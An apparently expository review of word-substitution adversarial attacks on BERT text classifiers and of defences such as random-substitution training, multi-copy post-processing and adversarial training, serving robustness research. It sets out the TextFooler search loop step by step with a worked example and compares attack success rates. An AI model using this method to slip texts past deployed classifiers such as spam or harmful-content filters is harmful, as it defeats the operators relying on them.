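# Data augmentation and post-processing as defences against word-substitution attacks on BERT classifiers

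## How word-substitution attacks work on BERT classifiers

Text classification means sorting pieces of writing into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and hostile reviews. Much of the research on it since 2018 has relied on BERT, a language model from Google that developers adapt to their own categories. BERT classifiers often label more than 90% of ordinary texts correctly, but replacing a few well-chosen words with supposed synonyms can change a correct label to a wrong one, even where a human reader would keep the original label. A word-substitution attack is a computer search for such replacements, and the altered text it produces is called an adversarial text.

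*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example. A BERT classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99 percent confidence, but when "spotless" replaces "perfect", it rates the sentence as negative with 100 percent confidence.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) proposes a two-step defence. The augmentation step trains the classifier on extra copies of the training texts in which random substitutes replace important words. The post-processing step is applied after training. When the classifier receives a text, the system makes several randomly substituted copies, classifies each one and adds up the scores. With both steps in place, the paper reports attack success rates below five percent. Without a defence, the TextFooler attack succeeded against the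 same model in 85 to 90 percent of attempts. How much the low figure means depends on how the attacks search for substitutions, which substitutions they may make and which system they query.

### From BERT to a classifier

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that takes a text as a sequence of word pieces and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece. Common words form a single piece, and rare ones break into several. Training has two phases. In pre-training, developers train the network to predict hidden pieces from the words on both sides, using about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, they add one output layer and continue training the whole network, which has 110 million parameters in the base version, on labelled texts.

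The output layer is simple. BERT places a special marker before every text, and the final vector at that marker, 768 numbers long in the base version, serves as a summary of the whole. The layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights with one row per class. Out comes one raw score per class, the logit. The class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits l₁ to l_K of K classes into probabilities:

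p_j = exp(l_j) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K))

Hauser and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of BERT on two datasets. AG News contains news items, averaging about 44 words, in four classes (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech). Yelp contains reviews labelled positive or negative, and the group kept only those of up to about 80 words. Two passes over the training data took 19 minutes for AG News and 32 for Yelp. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test texts classified correctly, was 94.57 percent on AG News and 97.31 percent on Yelp.

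### The attack loop

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, published TextFooler, which later attack papers took as their baseline. It assumes a black-box setting. The attacker knows nothing of the model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit any text and read off the predicted class and the confidence scores. Each submission is a query. (An attacker who holds the parameters can find the important words from gradients instead.)

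Morris and colleagues describe every attack of this family as a combination of a goal (here, any wrong class), a transformation that proposes new texts, constraints that rule some of them out, and a search method that decides what to try next. In TextFooler they fit together like this:

1. The attack deletes each word of the text X in turn, queries the classifier, and records how far the probability of the correct class y falls. The importance of a word w is I(w) = p_y(X) − p_y(X without w). If the deletion alone flips the answer, the attack adds the amount by which the new class has gained. It then sorts the words by importance and strikes out stop words such as "the" and "when".
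2. For the most important word it draws up a candidate set, the words it may put in that place. TextFooler takes up to 50 near neighbours of the word in a space of word vectors.
3. It throws out candidates with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and throws out those that move the text too far from its earlier meaning, as a sentence-encoding model measures it.
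4. It queries the classifier with each text that is left. If one or more of them flip the answer, the attack takes the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that pushes the correct class lowest, provided that the candidate lowers it at all, and goes back to step 2 with the next word on the list.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list with the answer unchanged.

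This search is greedy, meaning that it never reverses a swap, so it takes far fewer queries than trying every combination. Ten replaceable words with 50 candidates each allow more than 10¹⁷ different texts, too many for any attacker to try. TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words, then at most 50 per word to test replacements. Jin and colleagues counted an average of 357 queries per text against BERT on AG News and 1,134 on film reviews of about 215 words.

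In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested how much ranking words by importance contributes to their attack, using a task in which BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's accuracy was 85.1 percent before the attack. It fell to 7.9 percent when the most important words were replaced first, 20.2 percent when the order was random, and 27.2 percent when the least important words were replaced first. A good ranking makes the attack considerably stronger, but even the worst possible ranking made most of BERT's correct answers wrong, so a defence that only disrupts the ranking cannot be relied on.

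### A review goes through the loop

Take an invented film review: "A charming film with a superb cast and a clever script." All scores that follow are invented too. The classifier gives it a logit of 2.1 for "positive" and −1.1 for "negative", which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.96 for "positive". Deleting the words one at a time gives this ranking, with stop words left out:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
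|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| charming | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| clever | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| cast | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| script | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "superb". Suppose the candidates are "excellent", "splendid", "grandiose", "superbly" and "haughty". The attack discards "superbly" because it is an adverb and "haughty" because it fails the sentence check. It then queries the classifier with each of the other three and gets a "positive" score of 0.95 for "excellent", 0.92 for "splendid" and 0.62 for "grandiose". The classifier still predicts "positive" in every case, so the attack keeps "grandiose", which has the lowest score, and moves on to the next word.

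The attack then tries four replacements for "charming" in the text that now contains "grandiose". The probability of a positive label is 0.64 with "delightful", 0.59 with "lovely", 0.44 with "quaint" and 0.41 with "ravishing", so the last two change the prediction to negative. "Ravishing" lowers the probability more, but the attack chooses "quaint" because that text has the higher sentence similarity. The result is "A quaint film with a grandiose cast and a clever script", with "clever" left unchanged, which the classifier labels negative with a probability of 0.56. The attack used 19 queries: one for the original, eleven for the deletions (it scores stop words before discarding them) and seven for candidates.

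The attack loop passed over good synonyms such as "excellent" because they barely changed the score. It selects the words that change the score most, so any odd words in the candidate set are the most likely to end up in the text. Whether the altered text still means the same to a reader depends heavily on how strict the filters are.

### Word similarity and sentence similarity

Both filters use the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

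For single words the difficulty is antonyms. Ordinary word vectors come from the company that words keep, and opposites keep much the same company. In one widely used set, GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", as Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, showed. Their remedy is to adjust finished vectors with the help of dictionaries. With distance d defined as 1 minus the cosine, the procedure minimises a sum of three costs:

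- for each of 12,802 antonym pairs, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until their cosine is 0;
- for each of 31,828 synonym pairs, d itself, which pulls the two words together;
- for each pair of words that were neighbours at the start, any increase in their distance, which keeps the rest of the space in shape.

After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Those of "British" include "London" and "BBC", so a word still cannot always be replaced by its neighbour. Below, word similarity means the cosine similarity of two words' counter-fitted vectors. Jin and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 in their paper, but the version of TextFooler in the TextAttack software, which Hauser and colleagues used, requires only 0.5.

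To compare whole texts, the attacks use the model from *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which turns a sentence into a single vector, and measure similarity as the cosine of two such vectors. A threshold on this similarity can be stricter or looser than it looks, because the attacks apply it differently. The TextAttack versions of TextFooler and BAE, another of the four attacks in the 2021 study, compare only a window of 15 words around the change, and they skip the comparison for texts shorter than that. (The invented review has eleven words, so they would not have checked it.) TextFooler also compares each new text with the version just before the latest swap instead of the original. Many small changes, each within the limit, can therefore add up to a text that is very different from the original.

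### The four attacks of the 2021 study

Besides TextFooler, Hauser and colleagues ran three other attacks, all in their TextAttack versions, on 1,000 random test texts from each collection.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the PWWS attack, which takes its candidates from WordNet, a hand-built English database that groups synonyms. PWWS ranks words differently from TextFooler. For each word, it finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct class, then weights that drop by the word's influence, measured by replacing the word with an "unknown" token. An influential word with no harmful synonym therefore ranks lower. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" was enough to change a news item's predicted class from Sci/Tech to World, though the classifier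 was an older type of network than BERT. The original attack also swapped names of people and places, but the TextAttack version uses only WordNet.

BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, uses BERT's word predictions to attack BERT classifiers. A pre-trained BERT reads the text and proposes the most likely words for each position. The attack leaves the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Even so, the model does not check whether the words it proposes are synonyms of the original. Li and colleagues filtered out antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers, but the settings that Morris and colleagues list for the TextAttack version include no such filter.

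BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses the same kind of model but masks the word to be replaced. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that the model may well predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good", so they rely on a sentence-similarity threshold and a part-of-speech check to catch such cases.

The table gives the settings of the 2021 study and the success of each attack on undefended BERT. All four attacks also leave stop words unchanged and never change the same word twice.

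| Attack | Source of candidates | Further constraints | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | word similarity at least 0.5; sentence similarity at least 0.878; same part of speech | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | 64.95% | 92.23% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 proposals from a BERT language model | sentence similarity at least 0.2; at most 40% of words | 79.43% | 93.47% |
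| BAE | 50 proposals from a BERT language model | sentence similarity at least 0.936; same part of speech | 14.27% | 31.50% |

BERT-Attack and BAE both take about fifty proposals from the same kind of model and try them greedily. BERT-Attack accepts nearly anything, since a sentence similarity threshold of 0.2 excludes very little, and it succeeds more than five times as often as BAE on AG News. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because BAE also hides the word being replaced and checks the part of speech. Even so, the gap indicates that a success rate depends on the set of permitted swaps as well as on the classifier.

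Garg and Ramakrishnan set BAE's similarity threshold at 0.8, but TextAttack uses 0.936338, which is 1 − 0.2/π to six decimal places. TextAttack's threshold for TextFooler is 0.840845, or 1 − 0.5/π, on an angular scale, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. It looks as if someone converted BAE's 0.8 by the same rule and then applied the result as a plain cosine. If so, the version of BAE in the 2021 study had a stricter threshold than Garg and Ramakrishnan intended. This did not obviously weaken the attack, since Morris and colleagues measured a 55.6 percent success rate for their version against BERT on long film reviews, compared with 45.9 percent calculated from the original paper's figures.

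All four attacks were more effective on Yelp than on AG News. Ren and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in older networks, which were harder to attack on tasks with several classes than on tasks with two.

The loop has stayed in use since 2020. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, ran it with WordNet synonyms against newer classifiers on long film reviews. With the ordinary word-by-word ranking, it succeeded in 98 percent of attempts against a classifier built on Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, and in 70 percent against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. They also introduced a faster ranking that finds the most important sentence first and then the most important words in it, which saves up to a quarter of the queries.

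### Success rate and accuracy under attack

Papers in this field report the outcome of an attack in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, where the attacker attempts only texts that the classifier originally gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. *GenFighter* (2024), a paper on another defence, reports both, along with the average number of queries.

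TextFooler on AG News shows how they relate. The four AG News percentages in the table all fit a sample in which BERT classified 953 of the 1,000 texts correctly. TextFooler flipped 810 of these, and 810/953 is 84.99 percent. That leaves 143 correct answers among 1,000 texts, an accuracy under attack of 14.3 percent. In general, with A for accuracy before the attack, U for accuracy under attack and S for the success rate:

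U = A × (1 − S) and S = (A − U) / A

Belde and colleagues give the second form, which makes results from older papers comparable. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2 to 12.5 percent. That is a success rate of 86.7 percent, close to what Hauser and colleagues found in 2021. The results for BERT-Attack agree less closely. The original paper reported a drop from 94.2 to 10.6 percent, a success rate of 88.7 percent, which is nine percentage points higher than in the 2021 study.

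Not all papers define these terms the same way. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the success rate, which would give 15.0 percent in the AG News example instead of 14.3. The difference is small because BERT was nearly always right before the attack. For a classifier with 80 percent clean accuracy and an attack that succeeds half the time, this definition gives 50 percent, while the other gives 40. The same paper points out that the result also depends on how many queries the attacker may make, and that the field has no agreed limit. A defence can therefore look stronger just because the attack against it had to stop early.

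### Static, direct and adaptive tests

An attacker searching for word substitutions against plain BERT has only one system to query. Once a defence is added, it matters whether the attacker queried BERT alone or the defended system during the search.

In a static test, researchers run the attack against one model, store the adversarial texts, and then give these to another model or to a defended system. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) includes a test of this type under the name "static transfer attack". Every stored text fools the model it came from, by construction, so any text that the defended system gets right counts in the defence's favour. The attack had no opportunity to react to the defence. (Usage varies here too. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) contrasts "static" texts with "targeted" ones, meaning texts that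 an attacker made for a particular model, while other authors call an attack targeted when it aims at a particular wrong class.)

A direct test reruns the unchanged attack against the complete defended system, which scores every deletion and every candidate. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) write in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* that any defence should withstand attacks that query it repeatedly, as well as fixed adversarial texts. In a direct test of the two-step defence, each query returns the summed logits of several random copies. Hauser and colleagues themselves write that in practice the post-processing step "cannot be decoupled from a black-box attack", since anyone querying a deployed system sees only its final output.

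In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows how the defence works and redesigns the attack to get around it. Against a classifier whose scores vary randomly, the attacker might submit each text several times and average the scores before choosing a word. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, adds the condition that the attacker builds the attack after the defenders have fixed every detail of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

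## Training on randomly substituted text

Augmentation changes only the fine-tuning of BERT. Each altered copy of a training text keeps the original's label, so the classifier learns to give the same answer when words change. The procedure draws replacement words at random from the same kind of candidate set that attacks use. Because it doesn't search for the most damaging replacements, it takes far less computation than training on real adversarial texts.

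### The procedure

Fine-tuning takes the training texts in small batches and adjusts the network's weights after each batch. Hauser and colleagues add four operations to every batch:

1. Compute gradients, which indicate how strongly the classifier's output reacts to a small change in each word. Mark the most important 40 percent of the words in each text, and leave out any word that one of the four attacks treats as a stop word.
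2. For each marked word, build a candidate set from all words whose word similarity to it exceeds a threshold.
3. Draw one candidate at random and put it in place of the word.
4. Append the altered texts to the original batch, which doubles its size.

In the tests, the threshold in the second operation always equals the attack's threshold, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. An average AG News item of 44 words therefore has at most about 17 words replaced. The random draw is repeated for every batch, so each pass through the training data contains a different altered copy of each text. Training ran for twelve passes, compared with two in ordinary fine-tuning.

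Gradients determine which words are replaced, and only the replacements are random. This addresses a weakness of purely random noise. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) points out that such noise can fall on any word, while attacks concentrate on the words that most influence the prediction.

The draw itself is uneven. For a word w with candidate set C, the probability of the replacement v is

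p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σ (1 − cos(w, u)), with the sum over all words u in C,

where cos is the word similarity. Take a word with three candidates whose similarities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5:

| Similarity to the original word | 1 − similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1/0.9 = 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3/0.9 = 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.9 = 56% |

The least similar word is five times as likely to be drawn as the closest synonym, and a candidate with a similarity of 1 would never be drawn. Hauser and colleagues skew the draw this way because all four attacks tend to insert words of low similarity. Close synonyms seldom lower the correct class's score much, so an even draw would devote more of the training to swaps that an attacker would not choose.

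The skew towards the least similar candidates makes a change of meaning more likely, yet the altered copy keeps its old label, and the procedure does not check part of speech or sentence similarity. Hauser and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a text with 40 percent of its words replaced is still a valid input. They argue that the attacks have the same freedom, and that any constraints added to the attacks can also be added to the training.

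### Rare words and words from the wrong class

The words that attacks insert are the reason to expect any benefit from this training. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occur in the training data, and the table gives the medians.

| Attack | AG News: original word | AG News: replacement | Yelp: original word | Yelp: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
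| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

On AG News, TextFooler typically replaces a word that appears hundreds of times in the fine-tuning data with one that appears 18 times in 120,000 news items. BERT's pre-training text probably contained most of these rare words, but 18 occurrences give fine-tuning little basis for linking them to a category. Random substitution adds training examples that contain them. Twelve passes over AG News with up to 17 replacements per text produce as many as 25 million substitutions, most of which use the less similar words in the candidate sets.

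BERT-Attack does not fit this pattern, since its replacements are fairly common words. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose constraints let it pick more effective words, while the other attacks must choose among closer neighbours and depend on words unknown to the model. A second count covers common words better. For each word, they determined the class in which it makes up the largest share of the text. On AG News, this was the correct class for 66 percent of the words BERT-Attack removed and 23 percent of those it inserted, slightly below the 25 percent expected by chance with four classes. For TextFooler, the share fell from 67 to 25 percent. The attacks remove evidence for the right answer and often add evidence for a wrong one. The paper remarks that it would be unsurprising if this fooled a model that only counts words.

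Other groups also found that attacks tend to substitute rarer words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) used this tendency to detect adversarial texts. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also measured the frequency of word sequences. They ran six attacks against three kinds of network, including BERT, on news items and film reviews. In 91 percent of the adversarial texts, the words were on average rarer in the training data than those of the original, and in 94 percent, the pairs of neighbouring words were rarer. Counting pairs can expose substitutions that counting single words misses. In one example, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning", which is more frequent in the training set, but the result, "will be stunning by this tired retread", contains two word pairs that never occur there.

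A correlation of this kind could be a by-product of the search, but Lu and colleagues also tested rarity without any attack. They randomly altered film reviews to contain either rarer or more common word sequences, and the classifiers made more errors on the rarer versions. They then compared two forms of training in which each word becomes a weighted mixture of its synonyms' vectors. One used gradients to shift the weights towards whatever increased the classifier's error. The other used only frequencies, shifting the weights towards rare words or rare word pairs. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 36.2 percent after ordinary training, 65.0 percent with gradients and 67.5 percent with pair frequencies. On AG News the figures were 70.1, 85.9 and 84.4 percent. Frequencies guided the training about as well as gradients did, which is good evidence that unfamiliar wording accounts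 for much of the attacks' success.

### Results of the augmentation step alone

When testing their defence, Hauser and colleagues required replacements in PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE to have a word similarity of at least 0.5, as TextFooler already does. This rule alone cut the success rate of PWWS against undefended BERT on AG News from 64.95 to 16.38 percent and left BAE with less than one percent, so they did not test the augmented classifier against BAE. The table gives the success rates of the other three attacks.

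| Attack | AG News: ordinary | AG News: augmented | Yelp: ordinary | Yelp: augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 52.37% | 90.47% | 29.79% |
| PWWS, restricted | 16.38% | 10.73% | 33.26% | 10.52% |
| BERT-Attack, restricted | 20.72% | 18.61% | 49.53% | 16.49% |

On Yelp, augmentation removes about two thirds of the successful attacks for all three attack methods. On AG News, it removes 38 percent for TextFooler, 34 percent for PWWS and 10 percent for BERT-Attack. Word frequency is only part of the explanation for the weak result against BERT-Attack. If augmentation mainly helped by making the classifier familiar with rare words, it would do little against BERT-Attack, which uses common ones. But BERT-Attack also uses common words on Yelp, where augmentation works well against it.

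Clean accuracy hardly changed, rising from 94.57 to 94.82 percent on AG News and falling from 97.31 to 97.10 percent on Yelp, so the many odd sentences in the training data did no visible harm to performance on ordinary text. TextFooler attacks still succeeded against the augmented AG News classifier more than half the time. Random substitution in training cannot by itself reduce attack success rates below five percent.

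Attack success rates after augmentation are lower when the attack has less freedom. A stricter version of TextFooler compares every altered text with the original instead of with the previous version. This attack succeeded against ordinary BERT in 24.95 percent of attempts on AG News and 49.22 percent on Yelp, and augmentation reduced the rates to 16.11 and 13.74 percent. Training also needs fewer passes as the similarity threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.5, robustness was still increasing in the twelfth pass, while two or three passes were enough at higher thresholds.

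### Cost and effect compared with adversarial training

The established alternative is adversarial training, which adds real adversarial texts to the training data. Hauser and colleagues tried two forms. In the simpler one, they ran TextFooler on the whole training set, stored the results (103,026 texts for AG News and 179,335 for Yelp) and trained a new model on these and the original texts. In the more elaborate one, they used a faster attack to generate new adversarial texts against the current model throughout training. They ran all experiments on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

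| Training | AG News: time (h:min) | AG News: TextFooler success | Yelp: time (h:min) | Yelp: TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0:19 | 84.99% | 0:32 | 90.47% |
| Augmentation step | 5:33 | 52.37% | 9:08 | 29.79% |
| Stored adversarial texts | 45:14 | 56.20% | 56:53 | 95.12% |
| New adversarial texts during training | 160:15 | 34.54% | 107:56 | 59.52% |

The augmentation step takes about 17 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It makes six times as many passes over the data, and each pass takes nearly three times as long because there is twice as much data and computing the gradients and replacements takes extra time.

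AG News offers the fairer comparison with full adversarial training, since both methods made twelve passes there. Adversarial training was the stronger defence against all three attacks, but it took 29 times as long and clean accuracy dropped to 92.83 percent. It lowered TextFooler's success by a further 18 percentage points and nearly halved BERT-Attack's, to 9.38 percent.

The Yelp figures seem to reverse the ranking, but the group ran out of computing resources and stopped the adversarial training after five passes, before it had converged. Twelve passes at the same speed would have taken about 260 hours. The Yelp figures therefore compare the methods under limited computing resources and don't show which would do better if both ran to completion.

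Stored adversarial texts did worst, and on Yelp the model trained on them was easier to attack than ordinary BERT. (This increase implies a direct test, because the success rate in a static test could not have exceeded ordinary BERT's.) Hauser and colleagues suspect that Yelp is too easy to attack to yield good training material. On Yelp, 26 percent of the stored texts differ from their originals by only one or two words, compared with 11 percent on AG News. The number of training passes may also matter, because the models trained on stored texts had only two.

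### Why random copies leave gaps

Randomly substituted copies of a text can cover only a tiny fraction of the altered texts available to an attacker. If a text has N words and each has M possible substitutes, the attacker can choose among (M + 1)^N − 1 altered texts (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). For 20 words with ten substitutes each, this is 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Even if the attacker may change at most eight of the 20 words, about 1.3 × 10¹³ texts remain, and twelve passes of training include only twelve of them.

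A network does not need to train on every variant of a text, because it generalises from the variants in its training data to similar ones. But random substitution mostly produces typical variants, while an attacker looks for the worst. Suppose one variant in 10,000 changes the classifier's answer. Twelve random draws have about a 0.1 percent chance of including such a variant, so training will rarely correct the error. An attacker who uses changes in the classifier's scores to guide the search may find it within a few hundred queries.

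Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured the resulting gap on networks older and smaller than BERT. Their film reviews had a median of 10³¹ permitted variants. They added four random copies of every training text, sampled uniformly from the permitted variants, and then ran a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones. Accuracy under attack rose from 7.9 to 35.2 percent for a convolutional network. Certified training, which minimises a mathematical bound on the worst possible error, reached 75.0 percent with the same kind of network. Even 64 random copies per text did not bring accuracy close to that figure. Many of the remaining errors occurred only when the attack changed many words at once, and a handful of random samples leaves out such combinations.

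The gap between training on randomly substituted copies and certified training is narrower for shorter texts. In a second task, the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the attacker could alter only one of them. Training on random copies raised a simple model's accuracy under attack from 40.5 to 68.5 percent, and certified training reached 75.0 percent.

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, ran a similar comparison on BERT, again with film reviews. They allowed the attacker to change at most a tenth of the words and filtered the candidates more strictly than TextFooler does, which is why undefended BERT's accuracy under attack is already fairly high. A review counted as withstanding attack only if neither TextFooler nor a stronger method, best-first search, could change the classification within 2,000 queries.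 Best-first search can return to earlier versions of the text when its current path stops making progress.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Training time (ordinary = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 1 |
| 1 random copy per text | 50.3% | 1.5 |
| 4 random copies | 57.0% | 4.5 |
| 8 random copies | 60.9% | 8 |
| 12 random copies | 60.1% | 11.5 |
| Stored TextFooler texts | 49.0% | 56 |
| Stored best-first texts | 54.3% | 60 |
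| Worst of 1,000 random copies, at every step | 68.5% | 249 |
| New best-first texts at every step | 78.9% | 271 |

These results agree with the Zurich group's on the main point, that random copies beat stored adversarial texts on film reviews and take far less computation. The gain stops after about eight copies, and beyond that, choosing copies better helps more than adding more of them. Keeping only the worst of 1,000 random copies adds about eight percentage points, and replacing random sampling with a search adds ten more. Random copies do not beat stored texts on every task. For sentences of about nine words, stored best-first texts gave 84.6 percent and twelve random copies gave 84.2 percent.

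### Mixed representations and cheaper attacks

In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also found that training on stored adversarial texts helped little. They ran new attacks against each trained model, because they had found that retraining with a different random seed was enough to make a model look much better on stored texts. Under TextFooler, BERT classified 1.64 percent of film reviews correctly after ordinary training and 3.07 percent after training with stored adversarial texts. They attribute the small gain to the size of the search space, of which a fixed set of examples covers very little.

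Their remedy is to create training points between the texts, a technique known as mixup. Words do not mix, but the vectors inside BERT do. The method takes the internal vectors x₁ and x₂ of two training texts, together with their labels y₁ and y₂, and draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Combining a positive and a negative review with λ = 0.7 yields a point that the classifier should rate 70 percent positive. Either text may be original or adversarial, and a limited set of texts can produce an unlimited number of points.

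Mixing combined with stored adversarial texts raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler to 17.42 percent. Mixing alone gave only 2.66 percent, and adversarial texts alone also achieved little. The 17.42 percent came from mixing the single vector that summarises each text, while mixing the vectors of all word pieces gave 4.51 percent. With RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, mixing the word-piece vectors worked slightly better and raised accuracy from 6.35 to 51.84 percent. These are large relative gains, but the best BERT model still misclassified more than four fifths of the reviews under attack.

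Yoo and Qi instead made the attack fast enough to repeat during training. Their method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), ranks words by gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network instead of one query per word. It takes substitutes from the counter-fitted vectors and checks sentence similarity with a smaller model than the Universal Sentence Encoder. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268. Training begins with one ordinary pass over the training data. Before each of three further passes, the program attacks the current model until it has collected adversarial texts equal in number to 20 percent of the training set.

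The method defends well against its own attack, A2T, whose success rate on film reviews fell from 42.9 to 12.7 percent. It defends less well against TextFooler, whose success rate fell from 85.0 to 66.0 percent on film reviews but rose from 55.9 to 57.9 percent on Yelp. Yet the same Yelp model correctly classified 87 percent of stored TextFooler texts that had fooled ordinary BERT. A2T applies stricter limits than TextFooler, so the training texts never contained the looser swaps that TextFooler allows, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Hauser and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by matching the similarity threshold of their augmentation step to the attack's. Researchers are still studying how far training against one attack protects against others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines the question for systems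 that rank or score texts.

Adding more adversarial texts does not always help. In Yoo and Qi's experiments on film reviews, a 20 percent share of adversarial texts gave a more robust model than larger shares did. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports a stronger effect in ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT trained to answer questions. Shares of 10 and 20 percent worked best, and performance collapsed at 30 percent and above. The paper attributes the collapse to the model having learned the peculiarities of the one attack that supplied the examples.

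Variety in the training texts may reduce that risk. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, trained five Bangla classifiers on adversarial texts from paraphrasing, from translation into English and back, or from all their attack families together. Every attack had its lowest or joint lowest success rate after the combined training, but the differences were small. BAE still succeeded in 51.7 percent of attempts, compared with 56.2 percent after training on paraphrases alone, and TextFooler succeeded in 30.9 percent, compared with 33.5 percent. The group used one random seed and has not yet published success rates for the same classifiers without adversarial training, so the size of the overall benefit is unknown.

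## Classifying several randomly altered copies of the input

After the augmentation step, TextFooler still fools the AG News classifier in more than half of its attempts. The post-processing step adds further protection without changing the classifier's weights. The system applies this step to every incoming text, so it does not need to detect which texts are adversarial.

### The procedure

Hauser and colleagues process each text as follows:

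1. Make N copies of the text. In each copy, pick 40 percent of the words that are not stop words, all with equal chances.
2. Replace each picked word with a word from its candidate set, built with the same similarity threshold as in the augmentation step. Every candidate has the same chance.
3. Classify the copies s₁ to s_N, add up the logits of each class, and answer with the class that has the largest sum.

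With l_j(s_i) for the logit of class j on copy i, the answer is

y = arg max_j [ l_j(s₁) + l_j(s₂) + … + l_j(s_N) ]

where "arg max" means the class j for which the sum is largest. The main experiments use N = 8. The unaltered text does not contribute to the sum.

The draws are therefore even, unlike those of the augmentation step, which favour important words and dissimilar candidates.

### A reverted attack, step by step

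The classifier labelled the invented adversarial review "A quaint film with a grandiose cast and a clever script" negative with a probability of 0.56. Six of the review's words are not stop words, and 40% of six is 2.4, so each copy gets two replacements. The table shows four possible copies, again with invented logits.

| Text | Positive | Negative | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial text, unaltered | 0.40 | 0.64 | negative |
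| A **charming** film with a grandiose cast and a **smart** script | 1.3 | −0.2 | positive |
| A quaint **movie** with a **splendid** cast and a clever script | 1.5 | −0.5 | positive |
| A quaint film with a grandiose **casting** and a clever **screenplay** | 0.3 | 0.7 | negative |
| A **picturesque** film with a grandiose cast and a clever **scenario** | 0.5 | 0.6 | negative |
| Sum of the four copies | 3.6 | 0.6 | positive |

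The system outputs "positive", so this is a reverted attack. A simple vote among the copies would have tied at two each. Adding the logits breaks the tie because it gives more weight to copies on which the classifier is more confident. The positive logit is higher by 1.5 and 2.0 on two copies, while the negative logit is higher by 0.4 and 0.1 on the other two.

An attack stops as soon as the label flips, so its final text often lies just across the boundary between two classes, where the classifier favours the wrong class by only a narrow margin.

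### Why random changes undo an attack

Each copy keeps any given word with a probability of 0.6. If an attack changed five words, a copy keeps all five with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The exact figure is slightly lower because the number of replacements is fixed. It is 5.7 percent for a text with 25 eligible words, ten of which are replaced. Attacks that changed fewer words are more likely to remain intact, since a copy keeps a single adversarial word 60 percent of the time and a pair 36 percent of the time.

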